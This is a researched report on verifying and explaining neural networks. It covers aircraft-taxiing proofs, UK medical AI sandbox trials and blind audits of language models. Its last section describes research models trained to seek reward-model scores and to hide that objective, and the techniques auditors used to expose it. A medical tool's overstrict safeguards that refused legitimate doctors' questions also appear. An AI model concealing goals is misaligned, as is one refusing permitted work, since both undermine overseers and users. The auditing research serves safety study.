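The quality of the explanation depends on the verifier. In the small network, interval bounds alone cannot prove that a is irrelevant, because with b fixed they still allow y to fall to −0.2. A verifier that never branched would have returned {a, b}, which is correct but larger than necessary. Wu and colleagues measured this effect on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. With ε at 5%, the average explanation had 181 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with a faster one that could leave questions undecided.

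The explanation also depends on the order in which the software goes through the pixels. When the order was random, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 294. Different orders can produce different explanations of the same image. Each is valid, and no single pixel can be dropped from it, but none can be treated as the only reason for the answer.

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, a sampling-based method that selects segments of an image. They kept the pixels in each Anchors explanation and filled in the rest from 1,000 other images. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits held every time. They list VeriX at 100%, but the figures are not comparable because VeriX's guarantee covers changes of up to 5% in the other pixels, whereas filling them in from another image can turn a black pixel white.

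### TaxiNet's explanations

Boeing built TaxiNet as an experiment. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers that scan the image for patterns.

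Wu and colleagues trained a much smaller version of the network for VeriX. It takes a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels, has one layer of 20 ReLUs and one of 10, and estimates only the distance from the centreline. Its average error on test images was 0.82 metres.

An average like this can overstate how well a network performs. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, slides from the American space agency NASA, Brat warns that neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. If some go into training and others into the test set, the network is tested on images almost the same as those it was trained on. NASA researchers therefore put whole blocks of video into one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. They also made test sets that differed more and more from the training data, to see how quickly performance fell.

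With ε at 5%, the VeriX explanations for TaxiNet mostly marked the centreline and the more distant line on the taxiway. In some images they also included a patch at the bottom middle with no line in it. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network has to detect that the centreline is absent there. This seems reasonable, since a line in that patch would mean the aircraft was in a different position. A person asked to mark the important pixels might well have left the patch out.

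Explanations are slow to compute. With ε at 3%, an explanation took about two minutes for a network with two layers of 10 ReLUs and nearly two and a half hours for a small convolutional network.

Wu and colleagues' proof does not support their suggestion that modest changes, such as a change in brightness due to the weather, will leave the estimate acceptable and will not compromise taxiing. The proof holds only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a cloud dims those pixels along with the others. For each pixel in an explanation, unless the verifier timed out, it found a counterexample, which is an image within 5% of the original whose estimate differs by more than δ. The network therefore fails the ordinary robustness test at 5% on any image with such a counterexample. A uniform change in brightness might still be harmless, but showing this needs a separate proof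 in which brightness is the input that varies.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers compete every year on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines refined interval bounds with branching, runs on graphics chips, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

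ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks. Each of its 186 problems had a time limit of 116 seconds, and PyRAT took about two seconds or less on each of the first 25. The largest network in the main track was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements set for it. These covered changes to as little as a single pixel and as much as all 150,528 input values.

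Other networks were much harder to verify. The competition included three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. One recognises 96% of German road signs correctly. The winning tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 requirements, and no tool proved that any requirement held.

Vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had to be cut down to about 70,000 parameters. Even then, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 requirements with ε at 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result calls for caution because ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The makers of this benchmark had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared every image robust would seldom lose points.

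Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained in this way on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet:

| Images | ε | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

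The first two rows use the same network design, but training for the larger ε lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. Even 8/255 allows each pixel to change by only about 3%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN also did not reach an answer within 1,000 seconds in 5% of cases.

The networks in the competition that came closest to handling language were two classifiers that screen sentences, including medical questions to a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers, so the proofs don't cover the language model. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 requirements, proving 418 and refuting 662.

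Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because verifiers usually treat numbers as exact and computers don't. An input very close to a limit may therefore pass on one machine and fail on another. The 2026 organisers fixed one version of the software as the reference and accepted output discrepancies of up to 0.0001 without penalty. They acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right.

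### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran Boeing's TaxiNet in a closed loop, where the network's estimate steers the aircraft and so changes the next image the network receives. They used the flight simulator X-Plane and varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

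TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning and at a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. Surprisingly, it also did badly on clear afternoons, when the images were bright and sharp. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared.

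This is an explainability check, much like swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. The team also reran failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The controller then met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

Retraining on new images from the whole range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%. A version with extra images of the start of the runway and the crossing reached 86%, and only 0.5% of its runs left the runway, but it performed worse elsewhere along the runway. Fremont and colleagues say this performance is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

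These failures would all be hard to express as a distance between pixels. A shadow can darken one patch of tarmac by far more than 5% without changing the rest of the image. A small ε would exclude the shadow, but an ε large enough to include it would also include a vast number of images that no camera could take, and the network would almost certainly fail on some of them. Proofs about pixel distances are therefore better suited to sensor noise and some deliberate attacks than to weather.

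### A proof for the whole loop

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced pixel distance with a second network that generates runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers that stand for other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. They joined this generator to a small taxiing network that takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. The combined network has only four inputs, and its output determines the steering angle through the formula

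φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead should therefore steer about 1.5 degrees back towards it.

The researchers divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering angles the network could produce from any image the generator might supply. They used this range and the equations of motion to work out every cell the aircraft could reach next, then repeated the step. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error will stay on it. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it will reach a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and remain there.

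The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of runway, and Sydney Katz and her colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. This measurement can reveal parts of the training data that the generator has missed, but not conditions that the training data lack, such as afternoon shadows.

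The proof also doesn't cover noise. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) had already searched for sequences of noise that would make the same small controller fail, and found some that made it steer the aircraft off the runway. Both results are correct because they concern different sets of images, so a certificate that said only "proved to stay on the runway" would be misleading.

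*SAVER* (2024) estimated the effect of random noise by sampling. With noise on every pixel, an aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline had less than a 90% chance of getting within 1 metre of it over 100 metres of taxiing.

Later work has made the proofs for the closed loop more precise. Bounding the steering first and the motion afterwards discards the link between each position and its steering angle, just as interval bounds treat a + b and a − b as unrelated. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) avoids some of this loss by analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together over one or more steps. Each extra step adds two more inputs, so the calculation quickly becomes harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out another simplification: the original proof replaced a more elaborate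 image generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 problems about a taxiing controller joined to an image generator. The task in each problem was to determine whether the controller's output stays close to the value of a simple linear formula. One tool, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so its answers are not proofs. The image generator's limits also apply to all of these results.

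Another approach is to reject doubtful images while the aircraft is moving. Brat describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that looks for conditions under which a network seems always to give a certain kind of output, then tries to prove that they hold. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used rules from Prophecy as a guard in a model of TaxiNet, so that an explanation of the network also served as a safety check. The guard rejected 17.9% of readings and requested new ones, but in one of the model's five position bands, the network still put the aircraft in the wrong band for 56% of the readings the guard accepted.

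## The UK medical sandbox: language models tested with clinicians

No verifier can yet handle a full-size language model, so a hospital that wants to use such a model has to rely on test cases and on doctors' opinions of the results. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has been trying out such tests since 2024 in a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. Companies test products there with advice from the MHRA, which finds out where its rules do not fit the products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not cover explainability.

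Taking part in the AI Airlock does not mean a product has been approved, and the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the programme as "not a route to market". During the pilot, which ended in March 2025, MHRA staff did not review the companies' technical files or see the datasets used for testing. They considered this appropriate because they wanted to learn about the rules, not judge the products. The results are therefore the companies' own, although the regulator helped work out the test plans.

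### Four products and three settings

The pilot attracted about 40 applications. The MHRA looked for products that could benefit patients, were new, raised a regulatory problem and were ready for testing. It shortlisted nine and chose five after interviews, but one dropped out when the company behind it went into administration. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, participants had to pay for their own tests and data. These rules make sense for a short programme, but they favour well-prepared developers, so the results are a poor guide to how a typical medical AI product would perform.

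The pilot used three settings. The "simulation" was an expert workshop, without a simulator, where doctors, regulators, lawyers and engineers discussed a product and its risks. In virtual testing, the software ran on real or synthetic data in an environment that the company supplied. In the hospital setting, the software ran in shadow use on anonymised patient data. Because nobody acted on the outputs, shadow use could reveal errors and awkward workflows but not whether patients would be better off.

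One of the four products, from Philips, drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. Philips used one language model to generate 4,000 synthetic reports for testing and another to judge the summaries. Two radiologists then reviewed 70 summaries each. They agreed with the judging model's score for accuracy in 105 of 140 cases and for completeness in 91. The judging model also gave higher scores to summaries that made recommendations, including some recommendations, such as surgery, that the radiologists considered inappropriate. Time ran out before anyone assessed the product's clinical accuracy.

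### OncoFlow: rules against language models

OncoFlow prepares breast cancer cases for meetings in which specialists from several fields decide on treatment. One part of the software extracts facts such as tumour size from written reports, and another matches those facts to treatment guidelines. The company that developed it set out to test the common belief that simpler software is easier to explain but language models perform better.

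Its data were 9,000 histopathology reports, which describe tissue seen under a microscope, and 3,000 radiology reports, all from the hospital group Barts Health. The company used 80% of them for training and 10% each for testing and validation, so the test set had about 1,200 reports. It compared three extraction methods: hand-written rules that search for fixed text patterns, a language model trained further on clinical data, and a hybrid that used rules for simple items such as dates and a language model for the rest.

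The rules worked for dates and numbers but failed when the answer depended on linking several statements in a report. The final version used a language model and extracted the relevant information with up to 90% accuracy. If that figure applies to each fact and the errors are independent, a summary of ten facts would be entirely correct about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a clinician would still have to check it.

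For treatment matching, the company used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches the guidelines for relevant passages, then gives them to the language model along with the patient's details. The best version found the right guidelines 92% of the time and the right drug protocol every time. About 3.4% of outputs contained hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that were false or unsupported. The model also tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

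The hand-written rules clearly performed worst. But the MHRA gives no explainability score for any of the three approaches, so the difference in accuracy cannot be compared with a difference in explainability. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which covers a March 2025 workshop on explanations, cites earlier MHRA work that called the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. OncoFlow's result does not settle whether the trade-off exists, because hand-written rules are only one kind of simple model.

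### How LIME explains one output

OncoFlow used two feature attribution methods, SHAP and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. For a written report, it works like this:

1. The software makes many copies of the report, each with some words or phrases removed at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records a score, such as the probability of recommending chemotherapy.
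3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It looks for a weighted sum of the phrases that predicts the scores as closely as possible, especially for the copies with large weights.

In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d)]²

The sum runs over the copies z. Each zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains phrase i and 0 if it doesn't, f(z) is the model's score for the copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Each phrase's coefficient is its importance. Most versions also limit the number of phrases to keep the explanation short.

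Suppose a report contains the phrases "nodes involved" and "large tumour". The model scores chemotherapy at 0.9 with both phrases, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.2 with neither. LIME weights each version by its resemblance to the full report, here 1 for the full report, 0.5 for each copy missing one phrase and 0.1 for the copy missing both. The best linear fit then gives "nodes involved" a coefficient of 0.54 and "large tumour" 0.34. With equal weights, the coefficients would be 0.45 and 0.25, which for these numbers are also the Shapley values. The explanation therefore depends on how the analyst defines resemblance. The first fit also predicts a score of 0 for the copy missing both phrases, where the model gives 0.2, because that copy has little weight in the fit.

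Deleting words causes another problem with medical text. If LIME removes "no" from "no evidence of metastasis", the altered copy describes a patient whose cancer has spread. The model's score may correctly change a great deal, but a chart that lists "no" as an important word will not help a doctor much.

### Useful to clinicians, but faithful?

In OncoFlow's SHAP results, the most influential features were distant metastasis (spread to other organs) and HER2 status, which helps determine whether certain drugs will work. For treatment suggestions, LIME ranked lymph node involvement, the location of suspicious nodes and tumour size highest. A cancer specialist would expect all of these to matter. Clinicians reviewed the outputs to judge whether the extracted information was meaningful, trustworthy and fit for use.

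That review measured plausibility. The MHRA reports no test of faithfulness, although the company could have run a simple one by changing only the HER2 status in a set of reports and checking whether the output changed as much as the attribution implied. It could then have repeated the test with a feature that scored lower, such as which breast had the tumour. DeGrave's team ran a similar test when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

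OncoFlow also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and 15 valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features. Seven wanted a full breakdown of data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation with no reasoning. The survey is decent evidence that clinicians want explanations, but it did not test whether explanations help them catch wrong recommendations.

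The company also had the model write out the steps behind its outputs, and found that this made errors easier to trace. For example, if the model writes that a tumour is HER2-positive and that the guideline therefore recommends a particular drug, a doctor can check the first step against the pathology report and the second against the guideline. Finding a false step is useful even if the model did not rely on it. But correct steps may not explain the output, because the doctor still does not know whether the model relied on them. The earlier studies of stated reasons found that such text is only a partial guide to how a model will behave.

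Citations have the same limit. RAG lets the software show which passage of a guideline supports a suggestion, but the model might have made the same suggestion without the passage. A passage that supports the suggestion well may be enough for a doctor treating one patient, but a regulator who wants to know how the software will behave with the next thousand patients needs to know what it actually relies on.

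Participants in the March 2025 workshop made a similar distinction between users. Developers need explanations that help them find faults, and regulators need evidence about the model's behaviour across all cases. Clinicians want to know why the model gave this result for this patient. Patients mostly want a plain account that lets them give informed consent. The participants favoured a short summary with more detail on request, because too much information could reduce a user's confidence. They also wanted the software to show what it had left out, such as a patient's preferences and home life, which may matter to the treatment decision but appear nowhere in the reports.

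### SmartGuideline: no hallucinations in 436 answers

SmartGuideline, made by the British company AutoMedica, uses RAG on national clinical guidelines and a standard reference book on medicines to answer doctors' questions about treatment. AutoMedica compared it with ChatGPT-4o. Doctors received clinical questions at random and used one of the two systems without knowing which. People then checked every answer for hallucinations and for omissions, where the system failed to answer a question it should have been able to answer.

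| Version | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 | 0 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 |
| Later | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 | 3 |

The early figures count only major hallucinations, those that could affect a diagnosis or treatment. The count of 413 early answers from SmartGuideline may also be wrong. A separate MHRA report on hallucinations, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, gives 333 from SmartGuideline and 80 from ChatGPT-4o, which add up to 413, so someone may have mistaken the total for SmartGuideline's share.

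None of the 436 answers contained a hallucination, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 3/436, or about 0.7%. This bound applies only if doctors ask the same kind of questions in practice. AutoMedica took its test questions from the guidelines and the medicines reference that SmartGuideline searches, whereas a doctor may ask about something that neither covers.

The difference between the two systems is too large to be chance, but 23 to 0 overstates the difference in dangerous errors. Of the 23 hallucinations, 12 included information that was correct but not faithful to the source. Seven included factual errors and eight cited the wrong guideline, with some answers in more than one group. At least eight of the 23 therefore had neither a factual error nor a wrong citation. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison does not show how SmartGuideline would do against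 a current model.

The early version made few mistakes partly because it often refused to answer. Its safeguards were so strict that a slight change in wording could stop it from answering. Even the later version could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". AutoMedica gave omissions the lowest severity score, reasoning that a doctor cannot act on an answer they never receive. Some workshop participants thought that missing information could do as much harm as false information, especially if the doctor does not know it is missing. A visible refusal is probably safer than an answer that leaves out a drug interaction without saying so, but AutoMedica counted only failures to respond.

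To measure consistency, AutoMedica asked SmartGuideline each of 1,000 questions ten times. The ten answers usually differed in wording, but their average similarity in meaning was 94% on one automatic measure and 97% on another. Such averages can miss a small change that matters clinically, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg in an otherwise almost identical answer.

Nineteen trainee GPs then tried the software and rated some of its answers. All of them felt the answers had moderate or strong support from clinical consensus, and 83% rated the answers' explainability as moderate or strong. Most (72%) considered the information unbiased. The doubts were mostly about the guidelines themselves, which the trainees felt did not always represent diverse populations. These are again ratings of plausibility. According to the MHRA, the session did not establish how much explanation a clinician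 needs to trust an answer, and experienced doctors might have reacted differently.

### Over-reliance on chest X-ray software

Regulators often rely on doctors to catch software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without proper thought, weakens this safeguard. The company Newton's Tree looked for this bias with a dashboard called FAMOS, which tracks the quality of incoming data, changes in an AI system's outputs and how often staff agree with them.

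Newton's Tree installed FAMOS at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow to monitor commercial software that reads chest X-rays. The two sites had a similar mix of normal and abnormal cases. In an interim analysis, readers' agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds, a statistically significant difference. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with over ten years' experience each and one trainee, all working normal hours. The Glasgow readers were four trainees, who sometimes worked at night or in the early morning.

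The MHRA's summary calls this a pattern of over-reliance and attributes it partly to fatigue, time pressure and inexperience. The case study says only that the rise may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias. The two groups differed in both experience and working hours, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. A single reader could also account for much of the change, or the trainees might have learned to recognise when the software was right.

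How often a reader agrees with the software doesn't show on its own whether they are learning from it or relying on it too much, but it can if the software's error rate is also known. Suppose the software misreads 10 of 100 X-rays and the reader disagrees with it on only two. Even if the reader is right both times, they have accepted at least eight of the ten errors. If they disagree on ten X-rays, they may have caught every error or none, so someone has to check whether those are the ten the software misread.

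The Newton's Tree test cannot show whether explanations would have helped, because it did not compare readers who saw an explanation with readers who did not. In the workshop on explanations, some participants feared that doctors who cannot see a system's reasons will trust it blindly. Others warned that a little knowledge can make users overconfident, and that doctors may begin to doubt their own judgement when they overrule the software. The MHRA lists "explainability-driven over-reliance" among the risks that current usability standards do not fully address.

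The nearest experimental evidence is the dog-breed study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in which explanations only slightly lowered unwarned users' trust in a flawed classifier. But the participants were not doctors treating patients, and they rated the classifier as a whole. A hospital could run a better test by including known AI errors, randomly assigning clinicians to see the output with or without an explanation, and counting how many wrong outputs each group accepts. It should also count the correct outputs each group rejects, because an explanation that made doctors distrust everything would also reduce the number of wrong outputs they accept.

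### Phase 2: a guardrail that real users did not need

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, although some of the analysis continued into May. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 51 developers applied and seven products took part. Each went through a workshop, and three also went through virtual and real-world testing. The MHRA grouped the products by regulatory problem: software that drifts beyond its intended purpose, updates and monitoring after release, and AI for laboratory diagnosis.

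TORTUS is software that writes a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. Its developers tested two safeguards, first offline and then in shadow use. The first, which removes hallucinated content, worked well in both. The second, which blocks prompts designed to manipulate the software, greatly reduced out-of-scope content offline but had no significant effect in shadow use, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. Attack tests are still worth running because someone may try to manipulate the software later, but a good result does not show that it will behave well in ordinary consultations.

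In ordinary consultations, too, about 39% of real notes produced without active guardrails contained some evidence of content outside the product's purpose, such as text that could amount to a diagnosis. With guardrails, the figure was 20%. This drop seems to conflict with the finding about the second safeguard, unless the safeguard that removes hallucinations caused most of it. Either way, a disclaimer that the product does not diagnose would not have kept such content out of the notes.

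TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real-world testing. If that figure is the share of statements in the notes that were correct, about one in 90 was wrong. Workshop participants expected doctors to check less carefully as they got used to such accuracy, so the remaining errors would be harder to catch. The participants suggested monitoring how long doctors spend on a note and how much they edit it. These are indirect signs of how carefully doctors check, since a doctor may also edit less because the notes have improved.

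NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool writes discharge summaries. Its developers used it to test a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer and its assessors agree in advance which updates are allowed and what tests each must pass. According to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, the tests used synthetic data, and one possible update was replacing the underlying language model with a newer version. The plan blocks an update if measures such as the hallucination rate miss their thresholds. Evidence about one version does not carry over to the next, and the plan is a practical way to handle this as long as each update is tested on enough new cases to support its thresholds.

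The laboratory products raised a different problem with using clinicians as the standard. Octopath, which examines tissue slides, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. Molecular staining suggested that many of its detections were real, so a simple comparison with the pathologists would have counted some correct answers as errors. PANProfiler, which also examines tissue slides, explained its results with measurements of tissue and tumour composition, which another laboratory can check more easily than a heat map. The measurements give context for the results, but they do not by themselves show that the network relied on them.

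### What the regulator has adopted

The second phase produced 31 recommendations for the MHRA, manufacturers and the approved bodies, the private organisations that assess higher-risk devices. Its report recommends that the MHRA write rules for change control plans and explain when human oversight is meaningful. It also recommends that manufacturers design tests around real conditions, give clinical reasons for their thresholds and monitor whether doctors are still checking outputs. On explanations, the pilot report recommends guidance suited to the user, the risk and the time available, and the second recommends that manufacturers design explanations with clinicians. Neither report recommends that manufacturers test whether an explanation is faithful.

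Change control plans have progressed furthest. The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, according to *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* by the British law firm Hill Dickinson. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* lists a pathway for such plans among the changes. The Phase 2 report came out a month later, so its recommendation endorsed a change already under way. The pathway covers only products that an approved body has to assess. It excludes the lowest-risk devices and most laboratory tests, including PANProfiler, whose developers had used the Airlock to explore whether such a plan could work for them.

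The Airlock's findings also went to a national commission on AI in healthcare, which published its recommendations in September 2026. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepts all 44, which commits the government to act but does not in itself change the rules for any device. The MHRA published the response on 6 October and launched a third phase of the Airlock the same day. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the third phase will concentrate on monitoring products after release, and the reports on the first two phases are not formal guidance.

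## Hidden flaws planted in language models: blind audits

Doctors in the Airlock pilot judged whether explanations seemed reasonable, but nobody knew what the language models had relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did when they added hospital tags to X-rays. In a blind audit, one team trains a known flaw into a model, and a second team that doesn't know the flaw has a limited time to find it. The method's hit rate is the share of searches that succeed. If the first team also hands over clean models, the audit also measures the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models that the auditors wrongly flag.

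### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted a flaw involving reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, so a chatbot can learn to earn high scores without serving its users. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the team taught a version of Claude about 52 invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to seek high scores above all. Further training stopped it from revealing this objective when asked.

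The essay *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* adds that some of the model's bad behaviors came from its objective without being trained directly. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe had therefore found only an effect of the objective, and a team had to identify the objective itself to succeed.

Four teams looked for the model's hidden objective for "a few days", according to Marks. The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found it. The fourth could only send the model messages through its programming interface, and did not find the objective despite a long effort.

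Auditors could sometimes uncover the objective without examining the model's internals, by having it write the user's next message. This worked because the model had learned to keep the objective out of its own replies but not out of text in other voices. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that this technique revealed the objective in 1.2% of the original study's samples, and that having the model continue a text about "the assistant" revealed it in 11.4%. At those rates, an auditor would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing answer from 100 samples with the first technique, and a 91% chance from only 20 with the second. Both techniques almost always failed in the replication, which used a different model and somewhat different training.

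### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a layer's activity

Anthropic's interpretability researchers also used sparse autoencoders. A layer's activations are hard to read one at a time because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. From the activations x it computes the features f, and from those it rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original activations:

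f = relu(Wx + b), x̂ = Df

Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following sum as small as possible over a large amount of text:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises total feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a layer has just two activations, currently 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has features that point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, a total of 7, or from 5 units of the third feature alone, for a smaller penalty. If the third feature is mostly active in passages about films, a researcher can label it "films".

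An auditor can then look at which features are active while the model answers an ordinary question. VentureBeat reported that in the hidden-objectives experiment, some features were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even if the question was harmless.

In the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and their team added up each feature's activity at the point where the model begins its reply, then examined the 20 most active features. One of them was active wherever the model applied a bias, for example when it put a country's population in brackets, wrote a needless decimal place or recommended a film. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases. This suggests that the model had linked the biases to a single idea.

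But the researchers already knew which objective they were looking for. In the original Llama model, before anyone planted it, the feature responded mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms, so a blind auditor might have labelled the feature "science" and not examined it further. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a blind team.

### Reading internals or searching the training data?

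The contest between the four teams can't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the fourth had neither. The training data were unusually revealing. According to the numbers-go-up essay, some documents more or less stated the objective, and an auditor who found one would immediately understand most of what was going on.

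According to the replication, the original study had also trained its sparse autoencoder on those documents, so some features may have been easy to interpret because the documents had shaped them.

The best evidence on this question comes from automated auditors, because people know the answer after playing the game once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language model agent that played the same game many times with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent found signs in the audited model's internals that it recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

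A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be lower on a new model.

It is therefore fair to credit the internals with some of the success, but not to say how much. An outside auditor would also rarely get the training data, and an accidental flaw would probably have no document describing it.

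### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on many planted flaws instead of one. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, giving each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it or with documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to disclose its behaviour, using a lighter or a heavier form of training. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

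The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, used any extra tool it had, and then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each overall rate is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
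| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a second model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

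The improvement came from the second model, because the auditor used the tools badly by itself. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that option was available. The second model generated a varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the lighter training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same lighter training. On models with the heavier training, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat. The auditor sometimes wasted time on the tools' output. For example, altering activations to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

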